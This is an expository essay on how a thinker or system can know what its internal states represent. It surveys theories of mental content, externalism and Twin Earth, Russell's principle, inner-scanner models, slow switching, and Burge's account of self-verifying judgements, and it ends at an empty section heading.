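# How a system can know what its internal states represent

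## What it would mean to know what a state represents

A mental representation is a state inside a thinker that stands for something, usually something outside the thinker. Suppose that Ben thinks his friend Alice is in Washington. Something in Ben's brain stands for Alice, who is hundreds of miles away and has no part in what happens inside his skull. How could Ben know that it stands for her? The same question arises for a bird that remembers where it hid a nut, and for a computer program whose internal states stand for features of its surroundings. People have meant at least four different things by this question.

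The vehicle is the physical state that represents something. In Ben's case it is a pattern of neural firing, and in a computer it might be a list of numbers in memory. The content is what the vehicle represents, which here is Alice or, for the whole thought, that Alice is in Washington. *Mental Representation* (Martínez 2025) makes much the same distinction, and adds that the term "vehicle" lets researchers discuss a state before they have decided what it represents, or whether it represents anything. Vehicle and content have very different properties. The firing pattern lasts a moment and is located in Ben's cortex, while Alice is forty and in a hotel. A scientist could measure everything about the pattern and still not know that it had to do with Alice. The thought would also have the same content if Alice had missed her train and the thought were false.

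### What gives a state its content

Some philosophers explain what a state represents by what causes it. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* starts from, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Saul Kripke's picture of names, which Sider reproduces in *Kripke's Theory of Reference*, is a historical variant. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain. Someone at the far end who picked up the name "Richard Feynman" in the marketplace is then talking about Feynman, even if he has forgotten where he heard it and could not single the man out. Causation alone does not explain how a state can be wrong. Martínez illustrates this with a toy theory that nobody holds, on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a red wall and a white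 wall under a hidden red bulb both cause the same state in an observer, that state means "red wall, or white wall in red light", and it can never be false.

One solution appeals to biological function. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, but their function is to pump, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. On the usual view, pumping is the heart's function because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped, which is why hearts exist today. Teleosemantics, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan first worked out in full in 1984, applies this idea to representation. One mechanism produces a state and another uses it. In Millikan's version, the mechanism that uses the state determines its content. Roughly, the state represents whatever must be true for that mechanism to perform its function in the normal way. A representation can therefore be wrong, just as a heart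 can malfunction. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street as a cat. The content of the state is *cat*, even though the state is directed at paper.

*Semantics, conceptual role* (Block, 1998) describes another family of views, on which a representation gets its meaning from its role in perceiving, reasoning and deciding. For a symbol to mean *and*, for example, it is plausibly enough that a thinker finds it compelling to move from *p* and *q* separately to "*p* and *q*", and from "*p* and *q*" back to *p*. Newton's terms "force", "mass" and "momentum" are another example, since students learn them together by solving problems with them, rather than from definitions in independent terms. Error is a difficulty for these views too, because people make bad inferences with words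 they understand. Another difficulty is holism. If every inference counts towards meaning, the meaning of each expression depends on its links to every other. Block answers that a defender can count only some inferences, or settle for meanings that are similar enough.

None of these theories is generally accepted. Chalmers, in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, finds causal and teleological theories promising for perception but hopeless for a concept like democracy. He finds inferential theories better on complex concepts but unable to determine content in every case. Shea's *Naturalising Representational Content* argues for pluralism, on which no single account need cover every case. Choosing among the theories would not settle Ben's question, because a theory of content explains what makes his state about Alice but leaves open how he knows that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy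 states that teleological theories are not usually accounts of how anyone grasps or understands a meaning. Inferential theories come closest to answering Ben's question, because they hold that grasping a content consists in being ready to make certain inferences, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains. But being ready to infer things about Alice does not amount to knowing that one is thinking about her.

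### Content outside the head

The best-known reason for placing part of content outside the thinker comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Imagine a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H2O. It has some long formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, and it looks, tastes and quenches thirst as water does. The locals call it "water". Now go back to 1750, before anybody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth may be exact duplicates, down to their feelings and their interior monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and his twin's applies to XYZ. Whatever the two have in common inside, it does not settle what their words apply to. (Human bodies are mostly water, which spoils the duplication, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*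 (2013) reasonably treats that as an accident of the example.)

Putnam (1973) had framed the point as a conflict between two assumptions. The first is that knowing what a term means is just being in a certain psychological state, and the second is that a term's meaning determines what it applies to. The twins are in the same psychological state, but the term applies to different things for each of them, so the two assumptions can't both be true. Putnam's claim was about words, and other philosophers then extended it to thoughts. If Oscar's remark expresses a thought about H2O and his twin's expresses a thought about XYZ, the thoughts differ in content too. The view that content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history is called content externalism.

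Ordinary examples show the same thing without science fiction. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" still applied only to elms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", so a Briton and an American who can't tell the plants apart may be alike inside in every relevant way and still mean different plants by "chicory".

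John Searle, Tim Crane, Noam Chomsky and others reject the argument, for various reasons. Some philosophers accept it but hold that there is also a "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker. Millikan, in *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, doubts that narrow content would reassure someone worried about knowing his own mind. It would be as though he thought "this is thus" with no way of knowing whether "this" and "thus" picked out a thing and a property or nothing at all.

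A duplicate of Ben whose friend was a different woman with the same name and appearance could have the same vehicle with a different content. If so, it is hard to see how Ben could know the content without knowing which woman it represents. Philosophers have sharpened this worry with "slow switching" stories, in which a thinker moves from one planet to the other without noticing.

### Four things Ben might know

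Ben might have a usable grasp of Alice. He can pick her out at the station, and when he hears news of her, he adds it to what he knows about her and not to what he knows about somebody else. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), thought that anyone who judges something about an object must be able to distinguish it from all other things. He gave the example of a man who saw two identical steel balls at different times, has forgotten one of them, and remembers nothing that would distinguish the other from it. Evans concluded that the man isn't really thinking of the ball he seems to remember, since he could never recognise it and nothing else he could do would show which ball he had in mind. Millikan, in *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, thinks the example is slightly flawed, because an experimenter could turn up years later with the right ball and explain the whole story. But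 she agrees with Evans that this sort of knowledge is an ability. Dogs, for example, recognise their owners very well, presumably without having a theory of who their owners are.

Ben might also know that he is thinking about Alice. This is a fact about him, and he needs the concept of a thought to know it. Millikan cites evidence that children become able to think about thoughts only well after they talk fluently.

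Comparative knowledge of content is knowing whether two of one's thoughts have the same content. Ben may know that the person he is thinking of this evening is the person he was thinking of on Tuesday, without knowing who that person is. Similarly, a reader who finds two unsigned letters in the same handwriting can be sure that one person wrote both and have no idea who it was.

Finally, Ben might know what gives his thought its content, such as a chain of causes, an evolved function, or something else. He almost certainly doesn't, and nobody else knows with much confidence either. But people can know what they are thinking about without knowing what gives their thoughts content, just as they could recognise water long before they knew its chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same comparison for mental states, noting that being good at recognising them doesn't make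 anyone an expert on their nature. Equally, grasping an object, as a dog does when it greets its owner, doesn't prove that a thinker can report on its own thoughts.

### Russell's principle

Bertrand Russell gave the classic statement of the demand that thinkers know what their thoughts are about. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he found it scarcely conceivable that we could judge or suppose anything "without knowing what it is that we are judging or supposing about". Evans called this Russell's Principle and remarked that the difficulty had always been to explain what it means.

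For Russell, we are acquainted with a thing when we are directly aware of it, without inference and without needing to know truths about it. When Ben looks at his table, he is acquainted with the particular brown he sees, and he knows that colour completely just by seeing it. Russell's list of such things covers sense-data (the colours, shapes and textures that make up an appearance), remembered sense-data, our own thoughts and feelings, probably the self, and universals such as whiteness. He also held that every proposition we can understand consists wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted. So in the basic case, the object of a thought is part of the thought, and because we are directly aware of that object, we know what the thought is about just by having it.

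On this account, Alice herself is not a constituent of Ben's thought about her. We are not acquainted with physical objects or other people's minds, because we can doubt without absurdity whether there is a table at all, but we cannot doubt the sense-data. Bismarck, if he was acquainted with himself, could make a judgement that had Bismarck as a constituent. His friends could not, because they thought of him by way of their sense-data. People who know him only from history think of him as, say, the first Chancellor of the German Empire. Ben's thought about Alice is likewise made up of sense-data and universals, and its content is that exactly one thing fits a certain description and that this thing is in Washington.

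Millikan suggests that Russell set such a strict requirement because he wanted thoughts whose sameness nobody could miss. If two objects are both fully present to the mind, a thinker can't fail to notice whether they are one thing or two. People often fail to notice this when they think of things through descriptions. Ben can think of the woman ahead of him on the pavement and of the friend who lent him a book without realising that they are the same person.

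### Why nobody can hold a thought against its object

Russell's kind of acquaintance has few defenders now. A related idea is direct comparison, in which Ben would know what his thought represents by comparing it with Alice herself and seeing whether they match. This fails without acquaintance, though it is more tempting than acquaintance itself, for the following reasons.

1. To compare two things, Ben must have both of them available in the act of comparing.
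2. He can make his thought available, by thinking about it.
3. He can't do the same with Alice. She is in Washington, and she would be no more inside his mind if she were standing in front of him.
4. What he can bring in is a representation of her: a memory of her face, her name, a description, or (if she is in the room) a perception.
5. So the comparison that he actually makes is between his thought and a second representation.
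6. This tells him what his thought is about only if the second representation is of Alice, and he would need to know that in turn.

Ben could look at Alice, and light from her would shape what he sees. But he could use only what he sees her as in the comparison, and perception can misrepresent, as it did with the blowing paper. One could also appeal to what some philosophers call "Russellian" thoughts, which could not exist without their objects. Millikan answers that a woman must have a child to be a mother, but the child is not part of her. Ben's thought may likewise depend on Alice for its existence without containing her.

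Millikan also argues, more radically, that even if objects could somehow be present to the mind, their presence would not amount to knowing anything about them. Knowledge of a tree doesn't consist in the tree's presence, and she sees no reason why knowledge of something inside the mind should consist in its presence either. This argument rests on her explicit premise that minds are part of nature and that knowing one's own mind has to be knowledge in the same sense as knowing anything else. A convinced Cartesian would reject that premise, but the six steps above don't depend on it.

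The argument shows only that Ben can't have found out what he is thinking about in this particular way. He may still know what it is. The argument also applies to outside observers. A neuroscientist who records from Ben's brain while Alice walks in and out of the room has an advantage over Ben, because she can observe both the firing pattern and Alice. But she is still comparing her own representation of the pattern with her own representation of Alice.

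### The regress

Millikan argues that thinking of something cannot require knowing that one is thinking of it. Such a requirement would be one way to keep Russell's principle without acquaintance. Under this requirement, Ben counts as thinking of Alice only if he knows that he is thinking of her. To know this, he must think *I am thinking of Alice*, which is itself a second thought of Alice. The requirement applies to that thought too, so he must also know that he is thinking of her this second time, which takes a third thought of her, and so on. If the requirement were right, nobody could ever think of Alice.

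Let T be thinking of Alice and K(T) be knowing that one is doing so. The proposal makes K(T) a part of T. But T is also a part of K(T), since nobody can think about thinking of Alice without thinking of Alice. Each therefore contains the other, so a full description of either would never end.

Perhaps Ben doesn't need a new thought about Alice, because the thought about his thinking can reuse the one he already has. That would remove the loop through Alice, but a regress would remain. The thought about his thinking is also about something, and Russell's principle is supposed to hold for every judgement. Ben would therefore have to know that he was thinking about his thinking, then know that he was thinking about that, and so on without end.

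The regress leaves open a weaker claim, that everyone who thinks of Alice is at least able, or disposed, to notice that they are doing so. Millikan believes this claim is false but grants that it is conceivable, and the late development of thoughts about thoughts in children is some evidence against it. The regress does rule out actual self-knowledge as an ingredient of the thought. It also rules out some repairs. Ben can't make his thought be about Alice by intending to think of her, if that intention is already a thought about her. Nor does it help to say that he knows the object of his thought as the one with certain properties, because he would then have to think of those properties and, by the same principle, know which properties they were.

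If Russell's principle is true, the knowledge it requires is probably know-how. Millikan says that to think of Alice one must know how to think of Alice. This is not trivial, because people do many things without knowing how, such as flattening a carpet by standing on it or winning the lottery. On her view, thinking of someone is different because a thinker has working equipment for it and can do it well or badly. Know-how comes in degrees, and even someone who has it sometimes fails, as when a good cook burns the dinner. The ability she has in mind is recognising when two of one's thoughts are of the same thing, and she calls using this ability coidentifying.

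### Three comparisons

On that proposal, we compare a thought with another thought instead of with its object. This kind of comparison isn't mysterious. Suppose Ben believes Alice is in Washington, but then sees a woman on the pavement ahead and takes her to be Alice. He concludes that Alice isn't in Washington after all. He has brought a perception and a thought together without needing to think about his thoughts.

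Comparing what two representations are about is different from comparing the representations themselves. Whether the woman ahead is Alice depends on the woman and on Alice, so Ben can combine his two representations smoothly and still be wrong. For Russell the two comparisons would have been the same, because the objects themselves would be before the mind. If the objects are outside the mind, the two comparisons can give different results. Ben may have one thought of Alice and another of the city's mayor and never learn that Alice is the mayor, so that he has two thoughts of one woman. In Millikan's example of the reverse, she has known a Dr Peters for some time when she meets his identical twin, also Dr Peters, and doesn't realise that there are two of them. From then on she has a single thought for both men. However carefully she compares today's thought with last week's, they will seem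 to be about one person, until perhaps Dr Peters denies all knowledge of a conversation that she clearly remembers.

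## Whether content can be found by inspecting the state

Ben can't compare his thought of Alice with Alice herself, but the thought is in his head, so perhaps he could find out what it represents by looking at it. Many people would describe self-knowledge this way. When Ben notices a thought, the noticing seems a little like seeing it. Philosophers call this inner observation.

### What a scanner could detect

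In 1968 David Armstrong proposed a mechanical version of the idea, in which one part of the brain scans another without needing an inner eye. The scanner takes a mental state as input and produces a belief about that state as output. Later defenders have kept this basic design. Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) treats the scanner and traditional introspection as versions of one view, because in both an internal monitor justifies Ben's beliefs about his thoughts, much as eyesight justifies his beliefs about the room.

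The model would explain why people are sometimes wrong about their own minds, since a scanner can miss a state or misread it. Because the scan comes after the thought and is not part of it, Ben can think of Alice without knowing that he is doing so, and the regress that threatened Russell's principle doesn't start.

Suppose Ben has such a scanner. It could register which neurons were firing, how strongly and for how long, and that the same pattern had occurred on Tuesday. Perhaps it could also tell beliefs from desires, if the brain marks them differently. These are all facts about the vehicle. A property is intrinsic, like a man's mass, if a thing has it whatever else exists. It is relational, like being an uncle, if having it depends on how the thing stands to other things. If content externalism is true, being about Alice is also relational. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge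 of Content*, concludes that introspection could reveal content only if the intrinsic features of a thought encoded that content, whether we picture introspection as an inner eye or as a brain scanner.

An engineer could wire the scanner to output "thought about Alice" whenever a certain pattern occurred. The output would usually be true, but it would depend on a link the engineer had set up in advance. If the pattern came to represent somebody else, the label would stay the same. A neuroscientist who had learned to read Ben's brain would have the same problem. A scanner could instead copy the thought into its output. The output would then change whenever the content did, but the scanner would do this without identifying the content. That is a different account of self-knowledge, on which Ben reuses the thought and doesn't need to inspect it.

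### Inference, observation or nothing

Boghossian turned this difficulty into a general argument. If Ben knows what he is thinking, he must have inferred it from something else, observed it, or come to know it without any evidence. Boghossian argues that each option fails if content is relational. He called this a paradox rather than concluding that people don't know their own minds, and he was confident that one of the options would turn out to work, though he couldn't say which. When his collected papers appeared, he still thought nobody had satisfactorily explained how we could know our own minds if externalism is true, according to a review of the collection, *Content and Justification*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

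Gilbert Ryle held that we learn about our own minds as we learn about other people's, by watching behaviour. Boghossian offers as a counterexample the thought that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias. Anyone who thinks this knows at once what he has thought, before the thought has affected anything he does, so he has no behaviour to infer it from.

Boghossian also has a more general argument against inference. Many philosophers hold that an inferred belief is justified only if the believer can see what supports it. Boghossian illustrates this with Sam, who believes for no good reason that he is clairvoyant. Sam's clairvoyance happens to work, and it correctly convinces him that the President is in New York, against all the news reports. Yet Sam seems irrational, and most people would deny that his belief is justified. On this view, if Ben infers that he has one belief from another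 belief he has, he must already know that he has the other. If he could know that only by a further inference, he would need to know of a third belief, and so on. So Ben must know about some of his beliefs without inferring them. Those who think that a reliable process is enough for justification can avoid this regress, but they would still have to explain the arias.

Boghossian argues against the second option, observation, from the principle that nobody can tell that a thing has a relational property merely by inspecting it. Inspection reveals at most a thing's intrinsic properties, and people can't work out from these alone how it is related to other things. Being a dime looks like a counterexample, because it is a relational property that depends on a coin's place in an economy, yet people can see that a coin is a dime.

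Boghossian replies that people can tell a ten-cent coin's value by looking at it only because the mint stamps "ten cents" on it and gives it a particular size and design. He then imagines a country where all coins look alike and are made of the same metal, but a coin's value depends on which mint produced it. Nobody there could tell what a coin was worth just by looking at it, because they would also have to know something about its history.

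Boghossian thinks that thoughts are like the unmarked coins, though he allows one possible exception. Some philosophers believe that we think in a "language of thought", made of inner symbols with something like shapes. These shapes might correspond to contents as a coin's stamp corresponds to its value. Boghossian declines to assume this, and it wouldn't help much anyway. Someone who reads the stamp on a coin quickly infers its value from the stamp and from what they know about coins. And Oscar's symbol for the liquid on Earth could have the same shape as his twin's symbol for the liquid on Twin Earth, so the shape alone couldn't show which liquid the symbol represented.

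Boghossian agrees that people can see that a coin is round without knowing anything about the molecules at its edge, on which its roundness depends. So it would be a mistake to object that he demands too much knowledge of what makes a thought the thought it is. He denies only that people can find a thought's content by inspecting the thought, the way they can see a coin's roundness by looking at the coin.

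For the third option, Boghossian considers judgements such as "I am here now", which is true whenever anybody thinks it and needs no evidence. Tyler Burge has argued that some judgements about one's own thinking likewise make themselves true. Boghossian doubts that self-knowledge in general is like this. How well people know their own thoughts seems to depend on how much attention they pay, and adults know theirs better than children do. People also overlook their thoughts and make mistakes about them. These facts are easy to explain if self-knowledge relies on evidence, which people sometimes gather carelessly, but hard to explain otherwise.

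This last step is the weakest, because a process can go wrong, improve with practice and depend on attention without giving anyone evidence. Gibbons proposes that a conscious thought causes the belief that one is having it and passes its content on to that belief. On his account, the belief counts as knowledge because of how it came about, and Ben doesn't need to know how that happened. Gibbons admits that he can't say exactly what kind of causation is required. But if such a process exists, it is neither inference nor the inspection of a thought, and it could still fail occasionally.

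### Moved in the night

Philosophers illustrate the problem with the story of slow switching. Somebody drugs Oscar in his sleep and takes him to Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is XYZ. He wakes in a bedroom just like his own, and nobody tells him what has happened. Years later he returns to Earth the same way. This table uses arbitrary dates and follows the usual version of the story, in which each new concept replaces the old one.

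| Date | Where Oscar is | What his "water" thoughts are about | What he can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Earth | H2O | That he is thinking about what he calls "water", and not about gin |
| The first morning in 2001 | Twin Earth | Still H2O, so he is wrong when he looks at a glass of XYZ and thinks "that's water" | The same; nothing seems to have changed |
| 2010 | Twin Earth | XYZ, so the same thought about the glass is now true | The same |
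| The first morning back, in 2011 | Earth | Still XYZ, so he is wrong about a glass of H2O | The same |
| 2020 | Earth | H2O again | The same |

The contents of Oscar's thoughts change because he spends years drinking the local liquid and talking about it with people who use the word "water" for it. Nobody claims to know how long this takes, and there may be a period when it is unclear which liquid he is thinking about. If someone asked him in 2010 whether he had ever thought about a different liquid that he also called "water", he would wrongly say no.

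In another version of the story, Oscar gains a concept on Twin Earth and keeps the old one. Boghossian finds this version more interesting but uses the first for simplicity. Gibbons thinks the second is also more plausible, because it is hard to see how getting to know a new liquid could remove a concept of an old one. In this version, Oscar might think in 2010 about the XYZ in his glass and a minute later about the H2O he swam in as a child, using the same word for both and noticing no difference.

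Gibbons uses an example to argue that one of these thoughts could be about H2O and the other about XYZ. A man has two cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of the family, but believes he has only one. They look alike, and he has never seen them together. At dinner with his mother's relatives, he remembers a wedding and says that Vinnie sure can dance. Later, with his father's relatives, he remembers a different party and says the same thing. Each remark seems to be about the cousin whose dancing caused the memory that prompted it, even though the man would use either remark as evidence about "Vinnie" in the same way.

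### Whether Oscar must rule anything out

A natural first reaction is that nobody really gets moved between planets. Knowing something normally requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives, roughly those that are live possibilities in the circumstances. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* gives the example of someone who knows that his parents are in the room without having ruled out that they are perfect duplicates. Similarly, Ben can know that he is thinking about water without having ruled out that he is thinking about XYZ.

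Boghossian agrees about the normal case. He says a man can know he is holding a dime without checking for counterfeits, but not if the neighbourhood is full of them, even if he doesn't know about them. For Oscar, being on the other planet is a real possibility. He could rule it out only by reasoning from facts about his surroundings that he doesn't know, so Boghossian concludes that Oscar doesn't know what he is thinking.

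The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ted Warfield's answer that this shows at most that someone in Oscar's position would lack self-knowledge, not that externalists must deny it to everybody else. Peter Ludlow objected that less exotic switches happen all the time. People move between Britain and America, where "chicory" and "endive" swap meanings, and between groups of philosophers who mean slightly different things by "pragmatism". However, many such moves are too brief to change what anyone's thoughts are about, so Ludlow's examples don't put most people in Oscar's position. Warfield's answer still conflicts with Descartes's view that he would know what he was thinking even if a demon were deceiving him about everything else, because it implies that a fact about someone's surroundings could take that knowledge away.

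Gibbons makes the bolder claim that even Oscar knows what he is thinking. He imagines someone looking at a duck on a pond that also has decoys on it. If the decoys are good enough to fool her, she doesn't know that she is looking at a duck, because she would have believed the same thing if it had been a decoy. If they are crude, she does know, because she would have recognised a decoy as a decoy. She needn't have reasoned about decoys. Gibbons applies the same test to Oscar. If Oscar had been thinking about XYZ, he would have believed that he was thinking about XYZ, because his belief would have taken its content from the thought. He wouldn't have been wrong, so Gibbons concludes that he knows what he is thinking.

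This works only if the belief takes its content from the thought. A scanner that attached a fixed label to each pattern would fail the test, since it would still report thoughts about H2O in 2010. Gibbons therefore defends self-knowledge by giving up on inspection, as he acknowledges. The duck case also differs from Oscar's because the woman at the pond can tell ducks from decoys and would notice if one replaced the other. Oscar would report either thought in the same words and notice no change. He is right each time, but he lacks comparative knowledge of content. Philosophers disagree about whether he can know what he is thinking without being able to tell the thought from a similar one.

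### The memory argument

Boghossian's second argument was meant to show that being right each time isn't enough. Suppose that in 2010 Oscar learns from a friend that he was moved at some point, but not when. The friend asks whether Oscar was thinking about H2O or XYZ one afternoon in 2000, and Oscar has no idea. Ludlow later put the argument as follows.

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, then whatever he knew in 2000 he still knows in 2010.
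2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
3. In 2010 Oscar doesn't know that he was thinking about H2O that afternoon.
4. So he didn't know it in 2000 either.

Boghossian regards the first premise as a platitude about memory. He builds the second premise into the story, reasoning that a thought shouldn't be easy to know but hard to remember merely because its content depends on the surroundings. The third premise seems to follow from Oscar's inability to answer his friend.

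But people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, so the first premise isn't a platitude. Anthony Brueckner gives the example of a driver who knows there is a barn nearby and then enters a county full of fake barn fronts. The driver may no longer know this, even if he still believes it and it is still true.

Ludlow and Sven Bernecker attacked the first premise in another way, by denying that remembering preserves the old concept. On their view, the content of a memory depends on where the person is when he recalls it. When Oscar thinks back in 2010 to his thought about H2O, he has a thought about XYZ. He has lost something he knew, but nothing has gone wrong with his brain and he hasn't forgotten anything in the usual sense. Ludlow adds that this can be useful. If Oscar learned on Earth that people can drown in H2O, it helps him on Twin Earth to remember that people can drown in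 XYZ.

Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, objects that such a memory of one's own thinking would be false. Oscar wasn't thinking about XYZ in 2000, and a faculty that makes him believe he was hardly counts as memory. Kraay accepts that if the old concept has gone, the first premise is false. But then Oscar can't remember any of his thoughts about H2O, which is a lot to give up to answer one argument.

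Brueckner also suggested that losing the concept is a kind of forgetting, which would make the second premise false. Kraay disagrees, because if a surgeon botched an operation and destroyed half of a patient's memories, we wouldn't say that the patient had forgotten them. Kraay is probably right about the word "forget", but the choice of word matters little because, as Gibbons points out, if Oscar can no longer think about H2O, he can't remember thinking about it. In the replacement version, losing the concept is part of the story, so Boghossian can't exclude its effects on memory just by stipulating that Oscar's memory is fine.

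If Oscar keeps his old concept, the third premise looks doubtful. In 2000 he formed a belief about what he was thinking, and unless something has interfered with it, that belief is still stored with its old content. Burge and Gibbons both think he can recall it in 2010 and be right. His friend's question causes trouble because, to answer it, he has to choose between two liquids he has never distinguished. Gibbons argues that once Oscar believes the friend, he has to form two new concepts, and neither is quite the one he used in 2000, so he can no longer think the old thought. It is odd that learning something true should have this effect. But we can agree that Oscar can't answer the question and still reject that explanation, since he might remember the thought perfectly well and be unable to say which liquid it was about.

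On either version of the story, at least one premise of the memory argument is doubtful, so the argument doesn't show that Oscar never knew what he was thinking. Sanford Goldberg has given a version of the argument that doesn't mention memory. Once Oscar has heard about the moves, he can say "I am thinking that water is wet" and realise that, for all he can tell, the sentence might express either of two thoughts. Goldberg thinks that in this situation Oscar doesn't know which thought he is having. Someone who shares Gibbons's view can reply that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge, so the dispute is again over whether he needs it.

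### Davidson on objects before the mind

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987; reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001), Davidson accepts externalism but denies that it threatens self-knowledge. He compares beliefs to sunburn. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet it is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, a belief can be a state of a person's head even though we identify it partly by something outside that person.

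Ben looking inwards might still seem to be in the position of a doctor who looks only at the skin and can't tell whether the sun or something else burned it. Davidson replies that this comparison depends on a false picture of the mind as a theatre in which the self watches a show. If having a thought meant having some object before the mind, and the identity of that object settled which thought it was, Ben could always be mistaken about what he was thinking, since nobody knows everything about any object. Only an object with nothing hidden about it would rule out such mistakes, and Davidson says that there are no such objects. He concludes that having a thought doesn't require an object before the mind. We use objects to describe what people believe, but these needn't be in anyone's mind, just as we use numbers to say how much people weigh without supposing that there are numbers inside them.

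Davidson also offers an explanation of why speakers are usually right about their own thoughts. Anyone else has to use evidence to work out what Oscar means by "water". Oscar can't sensibly wonder whether he generally applies the word to the right stuff, because the word gets its meaning from whatever he regularly applies it to. He can still be wrong about a particular glass. Davidson claims this authority only for what people say about their present thoughts, so he can allow that Oscar has no special authority about the year 2000.

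Davidson's criticism of the mind as an inner theatre is persuasive, and it doesn't count against vehicles, the internal states that carry content. He thinks mental states are states of the body, and a firing pattern can guide what Ben does without Ben observing it. Davidson's positive account is less complete. It explains why Oscar couldn't be generally wrong about what his own words mean, but it explains little about how Oscar knows on a particular occasion that he is thinking about water and not gin. The account also depends on speech. Davidson argues elsewhere in the book that having thoughts requires understanding, and being understood by, a second person, which would exclude a bird that remembers where it hid a nut.

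### Whether it would help to put content in the head

According to Millikan, rejecting externalism wouldn't let Ben inspect the content of his thought. Her point that presence isn't knowledge applies to internalism too, since Ben would still have to recognise the content even if it were wholly inside his head. Others, including Katalin Farkas and Dorit Bar-On, have also argued that internalism conflicts with self-knowledge.

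Boghossian reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The main internalist proposal is a version of the conceptual role view, on which thoughts about water and gin differ in their causes and effects. This causal role is inside Ben, but it is still a relational property of the thought. As David Hume pointed out, nobody can discover what a thing causes just by looking at it. For example, you can't tell which lamp a light switch works from how the switch looks. Ben would have to follow the thought over time and infer its content, yet he seems to know straight away that he is thinking about water and not gin.

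The exception would be a theory on which intrinsic features fix content. Some British empiricists held that to think of something is to have an image of it, and that the image's intrinsic features determine what it represents. Inner inspection could presumably detect those features. But people can think without images, and a mental picture of Alice would serve just as well as a picture of her identical twin. Even on this theory Millikan has a point, since Ben would still have to recognise today's image as having the same content as last week's, and might get this wrong.

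Millikan is therefore right that Ben can't simply read off content even if it is in the head. But if content depends only on what is inside the head, it can't change unless something in there changes too, and a scan of the whole brain could in principle find the difference. On an externalist view, the content of Oscar's thoughts about "water" might change between 2000 and 2010 while his brain stayed the same in every way that bears on them, and then even that scan would find no relevant difference.

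## Knowing content by reusing the representation

The sentence "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the sentence "water is wet", so anyone who writes the first also writes the second. In 1988 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that thoughts about one's own thinking work in the same way. On his account, Oscar thinks his thought about water as part of a larger thought about himself, so he doesn't have to examine it to find out what it represents. Containment avoids the difficulty with inner scanners because Oscar never has to work out a content from its vehicle.

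Burge started from Descartes, who couldn't be wrong in judging that he was thinking, because judging is a kind of thinking. Burge extended this to judgements that also specify what one is thinking, such as "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration", and called them basic self-knowledge. *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004), a set of course notes, defines a judgement that one is in a certain mental state as basic self-knowledge if and only if making the judgement makes it true.

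1. Oscar judges that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. He can't make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so the judgement is true.
3. Something gives the thought that water is wet its content, whether a chain of causes leading back to H2O, an evolved function or something else.
4. That thought is part of the judgement, so whatever fixes the content of the thought also fixes the content of that part of the judgement.
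5. The judgement therefore can't be about one liquid while the thought is about another.

The same steps apply to Oscar's twin, with XYZ in place of H2O. Neither man needs to know chemistry or which theory of content is true.

Ben can mistake a stranger for Alice because how the stranger looks to him doesn't determine who she is. Oscar's judgement about what he is thinking can't miss its object in this way, because it contains that thought. He also doesn't need to be able to tell thoughts about H2O from thoughts about XYZ, since he isn't choosing between them. Similarly, someone who signs a document with a thumbprint leaves the right print even if she couldn't pick it out from other people's. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* points out that Oscar's judgements about his current thoughts would still make themselves true even if somebody secretly moved him between the planets.

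The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* reports the objection that the words "with this very thought" in Burge's example refer to the whole judgement, and so tie the judgement only to itself and not to the smaller thought within it. The simplest remedy is to drop these words, since the smaller thought is part of the judgement whether or not the judgement mentions it.

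### Copying a belief

Burge describes how two thoughts are related but not how a brain or a machine could produce that relation. Copying would be a simple way to do it. Suppose a system stores each belief as a separate inner token, and R is the token for the belief that water is wet. The table shows what happens in Oscar and his twin.

| Step | Oscar, on Earth | His twin, on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
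| Take R from the belief store | R is about H2O | R is about XYZ |
| Copy it | The copy is about H2O | The copy is about XYZ |
| Put the copy inside "I believe that ..." | The result attributes a belief about H2O | The result attributes a belief about XYZ |
| Store the result as a new belief | Oscar has a true belief about his own belief | The twin has a true belief about his own belief |

The same physical process goes on in both heads, and at no step does anything have to work out what R represents.

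Copying differs from containment because the copy is a second token, and copies don't always keep the original's relational properties. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote is worthless because a banknote's value depends on who issued it. An externalist therefore has to explain why a copied token keeps the original's content. On a causal theory, copying could add a link to the chain that leads back to H2O, much as a speaker does by passing on a name. On Millikan's theory, the copy's content would depend on how the rest of the system uses it. Both answers seem plausible for copies within one head, but each adds an assumption that Burge's cases don't need.

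A copy can also outlast the original. If Oscar stops believing that water is wet but keeps the stored belief that he believes it, the stored belief becomes false, though it is still about the right liquid.

### Psychological versions

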